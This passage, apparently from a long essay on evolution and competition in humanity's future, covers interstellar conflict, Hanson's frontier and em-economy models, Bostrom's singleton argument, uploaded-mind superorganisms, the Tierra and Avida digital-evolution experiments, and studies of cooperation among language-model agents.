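Gottlieb cites Kevin Kohler, who studied the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires and estimated that a government can hold together if messages take up to about three months each way and an army can arrive in about six months. Mars is within those limits, but Proxima Centauri, 4.2 light-years away, is far outside them. Some empires held together despite longer delays. Spain ruled the Philippines for more than three centuries, although for much of that time a reply from Madrid could take two years. No ancient empire waited decades for an answer, although Ćirković compares delays of years or decades to those of ancient empires.

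States on Earth often keep the peace without a common government, which some scholars attribute to democracy or trade. Torres replies that nothing guarantees either in space. Trade in goods between stars looks unlikely, because a settlement could make almost anything more cheaply than it could import it. But settlements could still send each other designs and discoveries by radio, and a society that destroyed its supplier would receive no more of them. Another proposed remedy is a singleton, a single highest authority that could prevent such wars.

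#### Attack and defence

Torres expects weapons such as redirected asteroids and powerful lasers to favour the attacker, and adds that with billions of species in space, victims might not know whom to retaliate against. Ćirković replies that defenders of a planetary system would have an overwhelming advantage in supplies and local knowledge, and could destroy whatever the invaders had come to take. He also dismisses the weapons "that could destroy entire galaxies" in Torres's *Futures* paper. By his calculation, scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns.

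His argument works better against conquest than against destruction. A 1,000-tonne ship moving at a quarter of the speed of light has a kinetic energy equivalent to about 700,000 megatons of TNT, far more than the combined yield of all the nuclear weapons on Earth. Any society that can send such a ship to another star can also use it to devastate a planet there.

A surprise attack between star systems would be difficult. If a ship left Proxima Centauri for Earth at a quarter of the speed of light, light from its launch would reach Earth after 4.2 years and the ship would arrive after 16.8 years. Anyone who saw the launch would have more than 12 years to prepare or retaliate. While there were only a few settlements, the direction of the attack would also identify the attacker.

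Within the Solar System, warning times would be shorter. Deudney points out that people who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Gottlieb responds that settlements spread across the Solar System could reach more asteroids sooner, and so prevent more natural impacts. He considers the overall effect on the risk unclear.

#### Something worth fighting over

Danaher mainly objects that isolated settlements would have little to fight about. He sees no reason to care what neighbours 200 light-years away are doing if they do not draw on the same resources. Ćirković adds that billions of undefended stars would be easier to exploit than a defended one. In the Lotka–Volterra model, the competition coefficients between such settlements would be close to zero. Divergence could also reduce conflict, because people with bodies suited to low gravity would have little use for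 the Earth's surface.

Fear and ideology remain possible motives for war. Torres imagines a society that wants to end suffering everywhere by killing every creature that can suffer. Such a society would not need to want anyone's territory, but it would have to be willing to fight a war that might last centuries.

Different conditions for war tend to hold at different distances. Settlements close enough to compete for the same asteroids are also close enough to trade and share a government. Government becomes impractical between stars, but so does conquest. Torres and Deudney's argument is therefore more worrying for the Solar System than for the galaxy, even though Torres relies mainly on interstellar distances.

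If populations kept growing, they would eventually run out of unoccupied stars. A population growing at 1 per cent a year multiplies about 21,000-fold in 1,000 years, but a sphere of settlement that has already expanded at the speed of light for 1,000 years would grow only eightfold in volume over the next 1,000. Neighbouring settlements might race to claim empty stars long before they fought over occupied ones.

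### Hanson's model of the frontier

The economist Robin Hanson modelled such a race in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In his model, "seeds" travel between scattered oases, such as stars. A seed that lands founds a colony, which grows for a time and then launches seeds of its own. The expected number that survive the flight is

G = R(s)/(C × A)

Here R(s) is the resources the colony has after growing for a time s, minus the fixed amount needed for launching. C is the amount needed for each seed, and A is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive. If a flight covers a distance x at speed v, a generation lasts s + x/v, and the lineage advances at an average speed of x/(s + x/v).

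Suppose colonies are 50 light-years apart and seeds travel at half the speed of light. A new colony has the resources for one seed, and its resources double every ten years. Half of the seeds in flight fail every ten light-years, so one in 32 arrives. Two lineages differ only in how long they stay at each star.

| | Early leavers | Late leavers |
|---|---|---|
| Years at each star | 50 | 100 |
| Seeds launched | 32 | 1,024 |
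| Seeds that survive | 1 | 32 |
| Years per generation | 150 | 200 |
| Average speed, as a share of light speed | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The late leavers have 32 times as many successors per colony, but they fall 50 light-years further behind every 600 years. The fastest lineages hold the frontier, and fitness matters there only for keeping a lineage from dying out. If colonies at the front had more than one surviving successor on average, some could leave slightly earlier and pull ahead. Selection for speed stops only when colonies average just one surviving successor and nearly all the seeds they launch die on the way.

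In Hanson's model, a colonist at the frontier acts as if to maximise speed while still producing a replacement. Colonists further back, where some of the oases are already taken, maximise the expected number of seeds that land on free ones, giving more weight to landings nearer the front. If a colony's growth slows with age and the risk in flight is constant, frontier colonists wait until the slowdown begins rather than leaving as soon as possible.

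#### What the result depends on

Hanson assumes that colonies differ in their values, act independently and pass those values on, not that most people want to expand. Ćirković objects that the urge to fill every niche is a product of natural selection and would fade once people redesigned themselves. But if even a few colonies kept the urge, they would reach the frontier first and the race would continue. Ćirković uses the same reasoning when he argues that a species devoted to making spaceships would outspread one devoted to making paperclips.

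The result is more vulnerable to failures of inheritance, because a colony's descendants might abandon its values during the centuries they spend at each star. In the Price equation, this change would appear in the transmission term and could cancel the selection for speed.

The effect of selection also depends on the number of generations. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short hops with long-range settlement, which involves few generations, so competition may favour different strategies. A lineage that crosses 10,000 light-years in hops of 50 light-years has 200 generations in which selection can act. If each hop is 5,000 light-years, it has only two, and the first settlers' choices largely determine the outcome.

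Property rights could also end the race. Hanson assumes that the first seed to land keeps the oasis, because nobody could enforce a claim to an empty star against ships moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also ignores differences in the resources needed to defend it. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he writes that colonists' behaviour will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. If they agreed in advance who could settle where, and could enforce the agreement, leaving early would bring no advantage.

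### Evolution at real frontiers

Biologists have measured selection for speed in the cane toad, which people brought to Australia in 1935 to control pests in sugar cane. Phillips, Brown and colleagues found in *Invasion and the evolution of speed in toads* (2006) that the front of the invasion was advancing about five times as fast as it had at first. The toads that arrived first in a new area had longer legs than those that followed. When the team later raised toads from different populations under the same conditions, the offspring of frontier toads still tended to move further, so at least part of the difference is inherited.

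Spatial sorting helps explain this. The fastest toads of each generation gather at the front, where they can mate only with other fast toads. Their offspring are faster still on average, even if fast toads have no more offspring than slow ones. Toads at the front also have fewer competitors for food, so ordinary natural selection can also favor speed. But speed has drawbacks, and *Virgins in the vanguard* (Hudson et al., 2015) found that females at the front bred less often. Like Hanson's early leavers, the toads that lead an invasion may not be the best at reproducing.

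Gaps between habitats seem to increase the effect of evolution on how far a population spreads. Williams, Kendall and Levine (2016) let small plants spread through rows of pots for six generations. Populations that could evolve spread 11 per cent further than those that could not when the pots formed a continuous habitat, and 200 per cent further in the most fragmented habitat. Space is an extreme case of a fragmented habitat, but human generations are much longer, and six generations of plants can pass in the time one child takes to grow up.

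Moreau and colleagues (2011) used the family trees of more than a million people to study the settlement of Quebec's Saguenay region. Women at the frontier had about 20 per cent more children who went on to marry there, and family size was heritable at the frontier but not in the older settlements. These settlers had free land nearby and needed little capital to farm it. A Martian family would depend on expensive air, water and shelter, so an empty planet might not encourage large families in the same way.

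Traits that spread at a frontier may not last behind it. In a 1998 mailing-list exchange with Hanson, Wei Dai suggested that the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders and leave the interior relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interior would stay that way for long, but he accepted that they would need a model to settle it. Evidence from the toads gives Dai's suggestion some support, since Lindström, Brown and colleagues (2013) estimated that toads at the front moved more than twice as far in a year as toads at the same site a few years later.

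#### Spreading and displacing

Spreading into empty territory displaces no one. In the example above, the late leavers travel at three-quarters of the early leavers' speed, so they can reach only (3/4)³, or 42 per cent, of the volume the early leavers can. Their share of the places within reach shrinks, but they keep everything they already hold, like the slower bacteria in surplus broth. People who stay on Earth would also lose nothing, unless the expanding lineage came back to take what they had.

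After contact, where free oases run out, survival would depend instead on defence and on the ability to live on what competitors leave. Frontier lineages would have evolved to move on quickly, so more patient settlers might use the same stars better and replace them. Hanson says the most serious omission from his model may be slower waves of settlers with different preferences. These settlers could live on resources that grow too slowly to interest the first wave, so the two lineages could share a region.

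## Uploaded minds that can copy themselves

Settlers on another planet would still need about twenty years to raise and train each new worker. An upload could reproduce in the time it takes to copy a file, and the copy would have all the original's skills and memories. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes how engineers might create an upload. They would learn how each small unit of a brain responds to its neighbours, record the units and connections in one person's brain, and run the resulting model on a computer. They would not need to understand how the whole brain produces thought, just as programmers can move software to a new machine without knowing how the software works.

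Nobody has emulated a whole human brain. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) cites a 2008 roadmap whose estimates suggested that this might be feasible by the middle of this century.

### What copying changes

Given enough hardware, an upload whose copies doubled in number every day would have more than a billion after 30 days. A human population that doubled every generation would take 870 years to grow as much.

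A copy of an upload inherits everything in the original's mind, including a lawyer's knowledge of contracts or a willingness to work for low pay, whereas a child inherits half of each parent's genes and none of their training. Selection among uploads could therefore act directly on learned skills and values. The transmission term in the Price equation would be close to zero at the moment of copying, although experience could change a copy's values afterwards.

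Uploads would also not need mates, so a rare kind of upload would not waste matings on the majority the way rare engineered flies did, and nothing would stop copies from diverging. But all uploads would need hardware and energy, so whoever paid for the hardware or made the laws about copying would control their reproduction.

### Bostrom's argument from competition

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will keep leading somewhere good because it has already produced consciousness, reason and culture. He thinks this record is weak evidence, partly because even a reliable trend can end. Also, if 99.9 per cent of planets with life lost it before intelligence appeared, intelligent observers on the rest would still look back on an unbroken history of success.

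He starts from the premise that people today reproduce far more slowly than they could. Someone who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm or egg banks at every opportunity, but few people do. Pregnancy and childhood also take time. For these reasons, the economy has been able to grow faster than the population, and average income has risen.

The next premise is that uploading would remove these constraints. Copies would need no childhood, and uploads that wanted many copies would soon outnumber those that did not. No economy could keep up with a population that doubled every few days, so without limits on copying, average income would fall until few uploads could afford another copy. A government that guaranteed every upload a minimum income would quickly go bankrupt.

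Bostrom then supposes that the minds best at surviving this competition might lack what makes life worth living, and he describes two ways this could happen.

In Bostrom's scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers", engineers learn to separate uploaded minds into modules and connect modules from different people. An upload that rents an arithmetic module and lets an executive module run its personal life outcompetes one that does everything itself. Eventually no whole minds remain, and perhaps nothing is conscious. Bostrom objects to a rich society that contains nobody who can enjoy it, not to machines replacing biological people. He accepts that modules might work well only in bundles about as complex as a human mind, in which case whole minds would stay competitive.

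In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers remain conscious, but selection removes their humour, love, games and art because dull, repetitive work pays better.

Bostrom doubts that art and jokes would survive among uploads by advertising ability, as a peacock's tail does. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, which uploads would not need, and an auditor could inspect an upload's abilities directly. Any displays that did survive might also have little value. He gives the example of the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people in the American Northwest, in which rival chiefs destroyed large amounts of their own property.

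A further premise is that nobody could stop such competitors from appearing. Uploads could prevent random mutations by checking every copy against the original, but learning, new abilities and new combinations of modules would still change minds in unexpected ways. Some people alive today would also gladly give up leisure to have more copies of themselves, and a few such people would be enough to produce these competitors.

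### Two lineages that reinvest at different rates

A small difference in behaviour can have a large effect on numbers. Suppose two lineages of uploads earn the same surplus above their running costs. One spends all of it on new copies and the hardware to run them, and grows at a continuous rate of 1.0 a year. The other spends a tenth of its surplus on music and friends and grows at 0.9. After t years, the size of the first relative to the second has changed by a factor of

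e^((1.0 − 0.9)t) = e^(0.1t)

After 50 years, the ratio of the faster lineage to the slower one grows by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. If the lineages began with equal numbers, the slower one would then make up 0.7 per cent of the population.

The slower lineage would also have multiplied by more than 10 billion billion, which no real economy could support. Suppose instead that each lineage starts with 1,000 members and there is hardware for a billion. The hardware is full in just under 14 years, when the slower lineage has about 200 million members. If both lineages rent their hardware, the faster one can afford to bid more for it. If the ratio of faster to slower members keeps rising at the same rate, the slower lineage will fall below 7 million members by year 50. If the slower lineage owns its hardware and courts protect its property, it can keep all 200 million.

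Bostrom distinguishes two ways of being outcompeted. A group may lose its resources and die out, or survive as a shrinking fraction of a growing population. He regards both as disasters, because fast-growing lineages would take space, sunlight and matter that others could have used for better lives. Property rights protect only what someone already owns, and in Hanson's model of the interstellar frontier, unclaimed stars go to whoever arrives first. A powerful lineage might also steal from others or persuade governments to change the law in its favour.

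A cap on copying would directly limit growth. The effects of a tax would depend heavily on who paid it and who received the money.

| Rule | Growth rate of faster lineage | Growth rate of slower lineage | Change in their ratio after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.90 | 148-fold |
| No lineage may grow faster than 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | None |
| 10% tax on both lineages' surplus | 0.90 | 0.81 | 90-fold |
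| 10% tax on the faster lineage only | 0.90 | 0.90 | None |
| 1% tax on the faster lineage, paid to the slower | 0.99 | 0.91, rising towards 0.99 | 8-fold |

These figures assume equal starting numbers and enough hardware for continued growth. In the last case, they also assume that the slower lineage spends the whole subsidy on copies. As that lineage becomes rarer, fewer members share the money, so each receives more and the decline stops. Its share of the population settles at the tax rate divided by the difference in growth rates. Here that is 0.01/0.1, so a 1 per cent tax could keep the slower lineage at 10 per cent of the population indefinitely.

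### Why Bostrom turns to a singleton

Bostrom proposes a similar policy of taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep the qualities people value. He doubts that voluntary spending would be enough. A million people might all want such minds to exist in the distant future, but each would know that their own contribution would make almost no difference.

A country that adopted the policy alone would grow more slowly than a neighbour that pursued only output. Selection would then operate between countries, and the generous country would lose influence, give up its policy or disappear. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could reliably control evolution, because it would have no outside competitors.

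*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and control major matters such as taxes and territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. Bostrom also counts a moral code that everyone enforces, or a world in which all advanced cultures share the same values. This definition is so broad that his conclusion is partly true by definition, since a treaty that permanently bound every country to the policy could count as a singleton.

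How quickly a generous country would lose ground depends on how much its policy slows its growth. With the 1 per cent tax, its uploads would eventually grow at 0.99 a year. A rival growing at 1.0 would gain on it by a factor of only about 1.6 in 50 years and 148 in 500 years, which would leave a long time to negotiate. Faster growth would shorten that time. These rates imply a doubling roughly every eight months, and if the economy doubled every month instead, the 148-fold gain would take 60 years.

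Bostrom also describes a way for less productive minds to survive without a singleton at the start. Unlike plants, uploads could form alliances, and they might use mind-scanning to prove that they would never change sides. In a war over resources, a coalition might win the support of less productive uploads by promising to protect them permanently. He considers this route wasteful and dangerous, and the victorious alliance would itself be a kind of singleton.

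His argument is conditional throughout. He says there is no strong reason for or against assuming that evolution would take one of these bad courses by default.

### Hanson's economy of emulations

Hanson had worked out the economics of falling incomes ten years earlier in *If Uploads Come First*, which imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and does not care whether more people like her exist. She agrees to a copy whenever the copy could earn enough for a life worth living, even if it had to repay a loan for its own hardware. Most lawyers might refuse, but a few willing ones could supply as many copies as clients wanted. Wages would then fall close to the lowest that any of them would accept, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers would be copies of one person.

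Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for each type of job would fall to the cost of running the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the work. If training cost $1 million and was split among 100,000 copies, each copy would have to earn only $10 more to cover it.

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) develops the forecast and calls the emulations "ems". He expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of hardware costs once 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. In his scenario, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans, each made up of all the copies of one person. The economy doubles every few weeks because factories can make workers as fast as they make machines. Ems work most of the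 time, and most are temporary copies that end after a short task.

Wages near subsistence are called Malthusian, after the economist Thomas Malthus. The economist Bryan Caplan, a critic of the book, writes on Econlib that the Malthusian model has failed for centuries to describe biological people, but he agrees that it would apply if people could copy minds like software.

Poor ems need not be hungry or in pain, and Hanson expects them to spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings. He also expects selection to change what they want. In his 1994 article, investors lend to capable people who will work for little, and such people multiply. But lineages that make copies for their own sake lose out in the long run, because copies that do not earn back their cost leave less money for later ones. Selection favours the highest long-term return on wealth, so a pleasure survives if it makes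 workers productive enough to cover its cost. Hanson's future differs from "All-Work-And-No-Fun" mainly in how many pleasures do so.

In another Econlib post (2016), Caplan objects that employers would copy the most robot-like people, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". If so, Hanson could not predict ems' behavior from that of ordinary people. The objection is strong because Hanson himself expected investors to look for people with extreme and pliable values.

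Biological people would lose most of their jobs in this economy, but they would not necessarily die out. Hanson argues that total wealth would rise, so people who owned shares or land could become richer even as they held a shrinking fraction of it. People who relied only on wages would need help. He would rather societies accepted uploads, but if voters forced politicians to act, he thinks taxing uploads to compensate those who lose out would be better than banning them. Without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban would only delay uploading until another country allowed it. In *The Age of Em* he adds that limits on copying would need strong surveillance as well as global coordination.

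### Copies that act as one organism

Shulman expects selection to favour copies of one person that cooperate over copies that compete with one another like strangers. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He compared such groups to social insects in a 2010 talk in Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

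The sacrifice uploads made for their group would usually be deletion. A group could save the state of a worker at her most alert, start a fresh copy for each task and delete it afterwards. Because fatigue and boredom affect people's work so much, Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks of less than an hour. The group could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, use the best performer as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. Uploads that feared deletion would resist both practices. Where wages barely covered hardware costs, even a modest gain in productivity would let the group outbid these uploads for the computers they needed to live.

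Some people might already accept such an arrangement. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that she dies. He also suggests that a soldier who would give her life once for her country might do so many times if other copies of her could carry on her projects.

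Selection inside a group can undermine this cooperation. Suppose 1 per cent of its members avoid deletion and so leave 10 per cent more copies in each round than the others. If their copies behave the same way, they will be a majority after 50 rounds, even if the group as a whole is falling behind its rivals. A group can prevent this by regularly replacing all its members with fresh copies of one loyal saved state. The members then hardly differ, like the cells of a body grown from one fertilised egg. Selection within the group has almost no variation to act on, so differences between groups determine which minds spread.

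A group whose members are at peace with each other can still attack other groups. Shulman imagines a war in which a first strike would destroy the enemy but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attackers. Self-concerned individuals would each face a 90 per cent chance of death, but a superorganism could replace its lost members with copies on new hardware and might consider the attack worthwhile.

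Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of these gains more efficiently. For example, an upload could agree before copying itself that the copy would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Restarting everyone from one state would also slow innovation, because there may be no easy way to combine what copies have learned in different jobs into one mind. Organisms and human organisations also share values more successfully on small scales than on large ones. Hanson accepts that copies trained for the same work would coordinate a little better, but he sees no reason to expect a superorganism the size of a civilisation. Shulman's argument is stronger for workforces than for whole societies, because a group that does many kinds of work loses more by keeping its members alike.

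### Futures that nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi considers competition more generally and defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. A world in which people deliberately let businesses compete for customers is not an evolutionary future, nor is one that results from a compromise between the most powerful actors.

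His historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land, so their communities grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer, although nobody had chosen that outcome for humanity. Competition can also change what people value, so a later generation that gained control of its future might make choices its ancestors would have rejected.

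Assadi identifies three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future. One is a world government, which could ban profitable but unwanted practices. Another is an agreement among independent actors to restrain themselves, as fishers in Alanya, Turkey, did in the 1970s. The fishers limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and enforced the system themselves.

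Such agreements would be easier if people's values converged. People might discover that many of their moral disputes were really about facts. They might all come to recognise the same moral truths, if there are any, or reach the same conclusions by reflecting on their own values. Assadi thinks each of these is possible but does not assume that any will happen.

Societies that still disagreed would have to verify that others kept their promises. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers tried to hide malicious code in software for inspecting nuclear warheads. The winning program looked harmless but could identify an object with very little nuclear material as a weapon. Uploads checking whether other uploads obeyed limits on copying would face a similar difficulty.

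The remaining condition is a strong defensive advantage, which would let a society ignore its competitors. Hunter-gatherers on some remote islands kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them. Distance might also protect some societies in space, and in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another. Distance would not protect uploads that rented computers from their competitors.

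If an evolutionary future is unavoidable when all three conditions are absent, its probability has a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Someone who gave each condition a probability of one half must accept at least a one in eight chance of an evolutionary future. Assadi offers no estimates of his own, but wants to show that dismissing the possibility requires great confidence about at least one of the conditions.

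His starting assumption is open to question, because competition may be too weak to remove everything unprofitable. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which he thinks harms their economies. He suspects that such policies survive because people are now far above subsistence and technology changes too quickly for selection to catch up. Uploading could remove the first protection by driving incomes down.

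### Tyranny and lasting error

Preventing competition between states would also remove a defence against bad government. Bostrom points out that people can leave a badly run state, its rivals can overtake it, and better-run countries can inspire reform. A singleton would have no outside world to correct it in these ways, and it might use surveillance and mind control to last for ever.

Uploading could make this danger worse. Shulman describes a government that assigns a loyal copy to watch each resident and replaces each copy before its loyalty can change. The same system could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Assadi quotes Caplan as observing that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Its rulers could avoid all change, which is easier than working out which changes threaten them.

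Well-meaning rulers who wrongly believed that certain minds were conscious might also subsidise those minds for ever and tax the conscious ones out of existence. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could reduce such risks by maintaining a variety of societies. It would still have to stop lineages from gaining influence over its tax rules, since any that did could use the money to copy themselves.

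Creating a singleton carries its own risks, especially if one country tries to do it by force. Bostrom accepts that even if a singleton is the only way to avoid disaster, what to promote now is a separate question. Assadi suggests that multilateral coordination may be a more promising aim than world government. He adds that if competition shapes history as strongly as assumed in these arguments, attempts to stop it may have little effect.

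### If nobody can upload a mind

Hanson's economy depends most heavily on uploading, because it requires brain emulation to arrive before other AI can replace human workers. *The Age of Em* assumes that such AI will be less than halfway to human ability when the first ems appear. That order looks less likely now than when he wrote the book, since AI systems already do a good deal of programming and nobody has emulated a human brain. Shulman's case for superorganisms also relies on human attitudes to death and loyalty, although in his Oxford talk he applied the idea to intelligent software in general.

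Bostrom's outsourcing scenario begins with pieces of uploaded minds, but he notes that artificial intelligences could also reproduce almost instantly. His argument that selection between countries would undermine a local policy applies to any lineage that passes on its rate of reinvestment. Assadi's argument does not require uploads, as the farming example shows.

Without rapid copying, the same process would be far slower. Two human populations growing at 1.0 and 0.9 per cent a year would take 5,000 years to reach the ratio that the two lineages of uploads reached in 50.

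## Programs and language-model agents evolving in experiments

Nobody can copy a human mind, but researchers have let computer programs multiply and compete for decades. They create Lewontin's conditions on purpose, so the results are weak evidence of how often those conditions arise elsewhere, but better evidence of what happens to lineages with a designed ancestor once selection begins.

### Tierra

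*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), by the biologist Thomas Ray, describes an early example, a virtual computer called Tierra. Most evolutionary simulations of the time scored each candidate by criteria the programmer had chosen, then copied the highest-scoring ones. Ray wanted programs that contained instructions for copying themselves. Any change that helped a program copy itself faster or survive longer would then spread without anyone scoring it.

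He wrote the ancestor himself. It has 80 machine instructions and does nothing except reproduce. It finds the markers at its beginning and end, subtracts their positions to get its length, reserves that much memory and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then runs as a separate program.

The memory in Ray's Tierra had room for 60,000 instructions. Once it was 80 per cent full, with about 375 programs, a routine called the reaper began deleting them. It generally deleted the oldest first, but programs that made errors moved up the queue. Tierra also flipped bits at random, usually one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. At that rate, 3 to 8 per cent of the ancestor's copies would contain a flipped bit.

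One such error produced a parasite. If a particular bit flips, the marker in front of the ancestor's copying routine becomes identical to the marker at its end. The program then measures its length as 45 instructions and makes offspring that lack the copying routine. Tierra stopped programs from writing in each other's memory but not from running instructions there, so a 45-instruction program could reproduce by using a neighbour's routine. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. They did not harm their hosts directly, but they competed with them for space and had less to copy. When hosts became scarce, most parasites could not find a copying routine and the reaper removed them. The hosts then recovered, and the two populations rose and fell like those of predators and prey.

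Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasite and dominated the memory for long periods, until a 51-instruction parasite evolved that could exploit them. Other hosts took over a parasite's processor and made it copy them instead, which drove the parasites to extinction. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest program to appear had 22 instructions and could reproduce almost six times as fast as the ancestor.

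Ray also turned off mutation to test competitive exclusion. Programs of 79 and 80 instructions coexisted in a stable cycle, while one of 93 instructions slowly lost to the 79-instruction program and died out. He then started a community with 20 sizes of host, and eight survived. When he repeated the trial with a parasite, 15 survived. All these programs competed for the same memory and processor time, so one lineage will not necessarily exclude others that need the same limited resource if a third lineage interferes.

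Nobody designed the parasites or the resistance to them, but Ray's rules influenced what evolved. Selection favoured short programs when every program received an equal slice of processor time, and long ones when longer programs received more than their proportional share. In one run of the second kind, programs grew to more than 23,000 instructions. A random change to ordinary machine code nearly always breaks the program, so Ray designed Tierra's language to make this less likely. He kept the programs inside a virtual computer because he feared that self-copying code able to evolve on real machines might become a virus nobody could eradicate.

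### Avida and the cost of mutation

Two of Ray's communities died out after their programs grew from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. Ray had not lowered the mutation rate as the programs grew, and he suspected that they could no longer copy themselves reliably. A program of 1,000 instructions picks up between 0.4 and 1 copying errors each time it reproduces, more than ten times as many as the ancestor.

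Researchers later measured the effect of mutation in Avida, a Tierra-inspired system that Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and C. Titus Brown designed in 1993. Its programs also compete for the resources they need to replicate. *Evolution of genome size in asexual populations* (2015) explains that the experimenter can set the mutation rate, program length and population size.

Claus Wilke and his colleagues used Avida to test whether the fastest replicator always wins. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), they started with 40 ancestors and evolved two populations from each, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the pairs, the leading program from the low-mutation population replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The team then had the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair,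 the slower program won once the rate was high enough, because mutations did less damage to its offspring. This is the survival of the flattest that Harris describes in his model of hills and peaks.

Suppose that a fast program makes 1.5 copies in the time a slow one makes one, but that 80 per cent of mutations ruin a copy of the fast program and only 40 per cent ruin a copy of the slow one. If copies receive an average of U mutations each, at random, the expected number of working copies is

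fast: 1.5 × e^(−0.8U)

slow: 1 × e^(−0.4U)

| Average mutations per copy | Working copies of the fast program | Working copies of the slow program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.38 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The experimenter can therefore reverse the result without changing either program. Wilke and Adami (2003) add that a population's average fitness can rise while its members evolve to replicate more slowly. *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms* (2004) describes one way this happens. The programs' instructions come to depend less on one another, so a single error damages less of the program, but the programs often replicate more slowly as a result.

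### Cooperation among language-model agents

Mutations in Tierra and Avida were random. Newer experiments use agents built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In some of these experiments, a model writes the instructions for the next generation, and the model's tendencies can bias what the new agents inherit.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of 12 agents play a donor game. Each agent starts with 10 units of a resource. In each round the agents pair off, one decides how much to give, and the other receives twice that amount, so giving makes the group richer but the giver poorer. No pair meets twice, so a donor benefits from giving only if later partners reward it. To make that possible, donors see how much the recipient last gave and a little about how the agent that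 received that gift had behaved. After 12 rounds the richer half survive, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write modified versions for themselves. Vallinder and Hughes ran this for ten generations, five times with each of three models.

On average, agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became richer over the generations. Those built on GPT-4o became slightly poorer in all five runs, and those built on Gemini 1.5 Flash did not reliably improve. Two of the five Claude runs failed to develop cooperation. First-generation agents in those runs gave away an average of 44 and 47 per cent of their resources, compared with 50 to 54 per cent in the other three. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation needs a minimum level of initial generosity. If so, the starting mix would decide the outcome, as it did with the engineered flies, but five runs are too few to establish this.

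Selection may explain only part of the rise in generosity. In six generations of the most successful Claude run, the survivors were more generous than the agents they outlasted. The new agents were often more generous still than the survivors whose advice they had read. Suppose a group gives 48 per cent on average, the surviving half gives 50, and the new agents write strategies that give 54. The next generation's average is 52, with two points of the rise coming from selection and two from the new strategies. If the survivors gave 48 per cent and the new agents 56, the average would again be 52, without any selection for generosity.

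Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they could not rule out such a bias. To measure it, they would have had to compare new agents' strategies against an unchanging background population. They also told the agents to maximise their resources and said that the best-performing half would survive, so an agent could work out a good strategy without selection. *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that variation biased strongly enough towards cooperation keeps a player cooperating most of the time, even when defection earns a higher payoff.

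#### Selection without rewriting

One way around the problem is to have the models write all the strategies before selection begins and leave them unchanged during it. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, did this with four newer models and the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting in any one round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies. Twelve agents with these attitudes then competed in a simulation, and more successful agents tended to replace the others until only one attitude remained.

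If chance alone decided the winner, each attitude would win a share of runs equal to its starting share of agents. When the three attitudes started with equal shares, aggression won between 2 and 27 per cent of runs, depending on the model and the prompt. This was less than the third expected by chance, so selection worked against aggression. Zúñiga Bolívar also tried starting with eight aggressive agents out of 12 and a 10 per cent chance that any move would be reversed by mistake. Aggression then won between 52 and 77 per cent of runs, a range that includes the 67 per cent expected by chance, so cooperation had largely lost its advantage.

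It can also disappear in large groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users, each with an assistant built on one of three models and told to be either selfish or public-spirited. The assistants played games in groups, and users tended to copy the choices of others who had earned more. Occasional mutations replaced a user's model or attitude with a random alternative, so the mutations did not favour selfishness.

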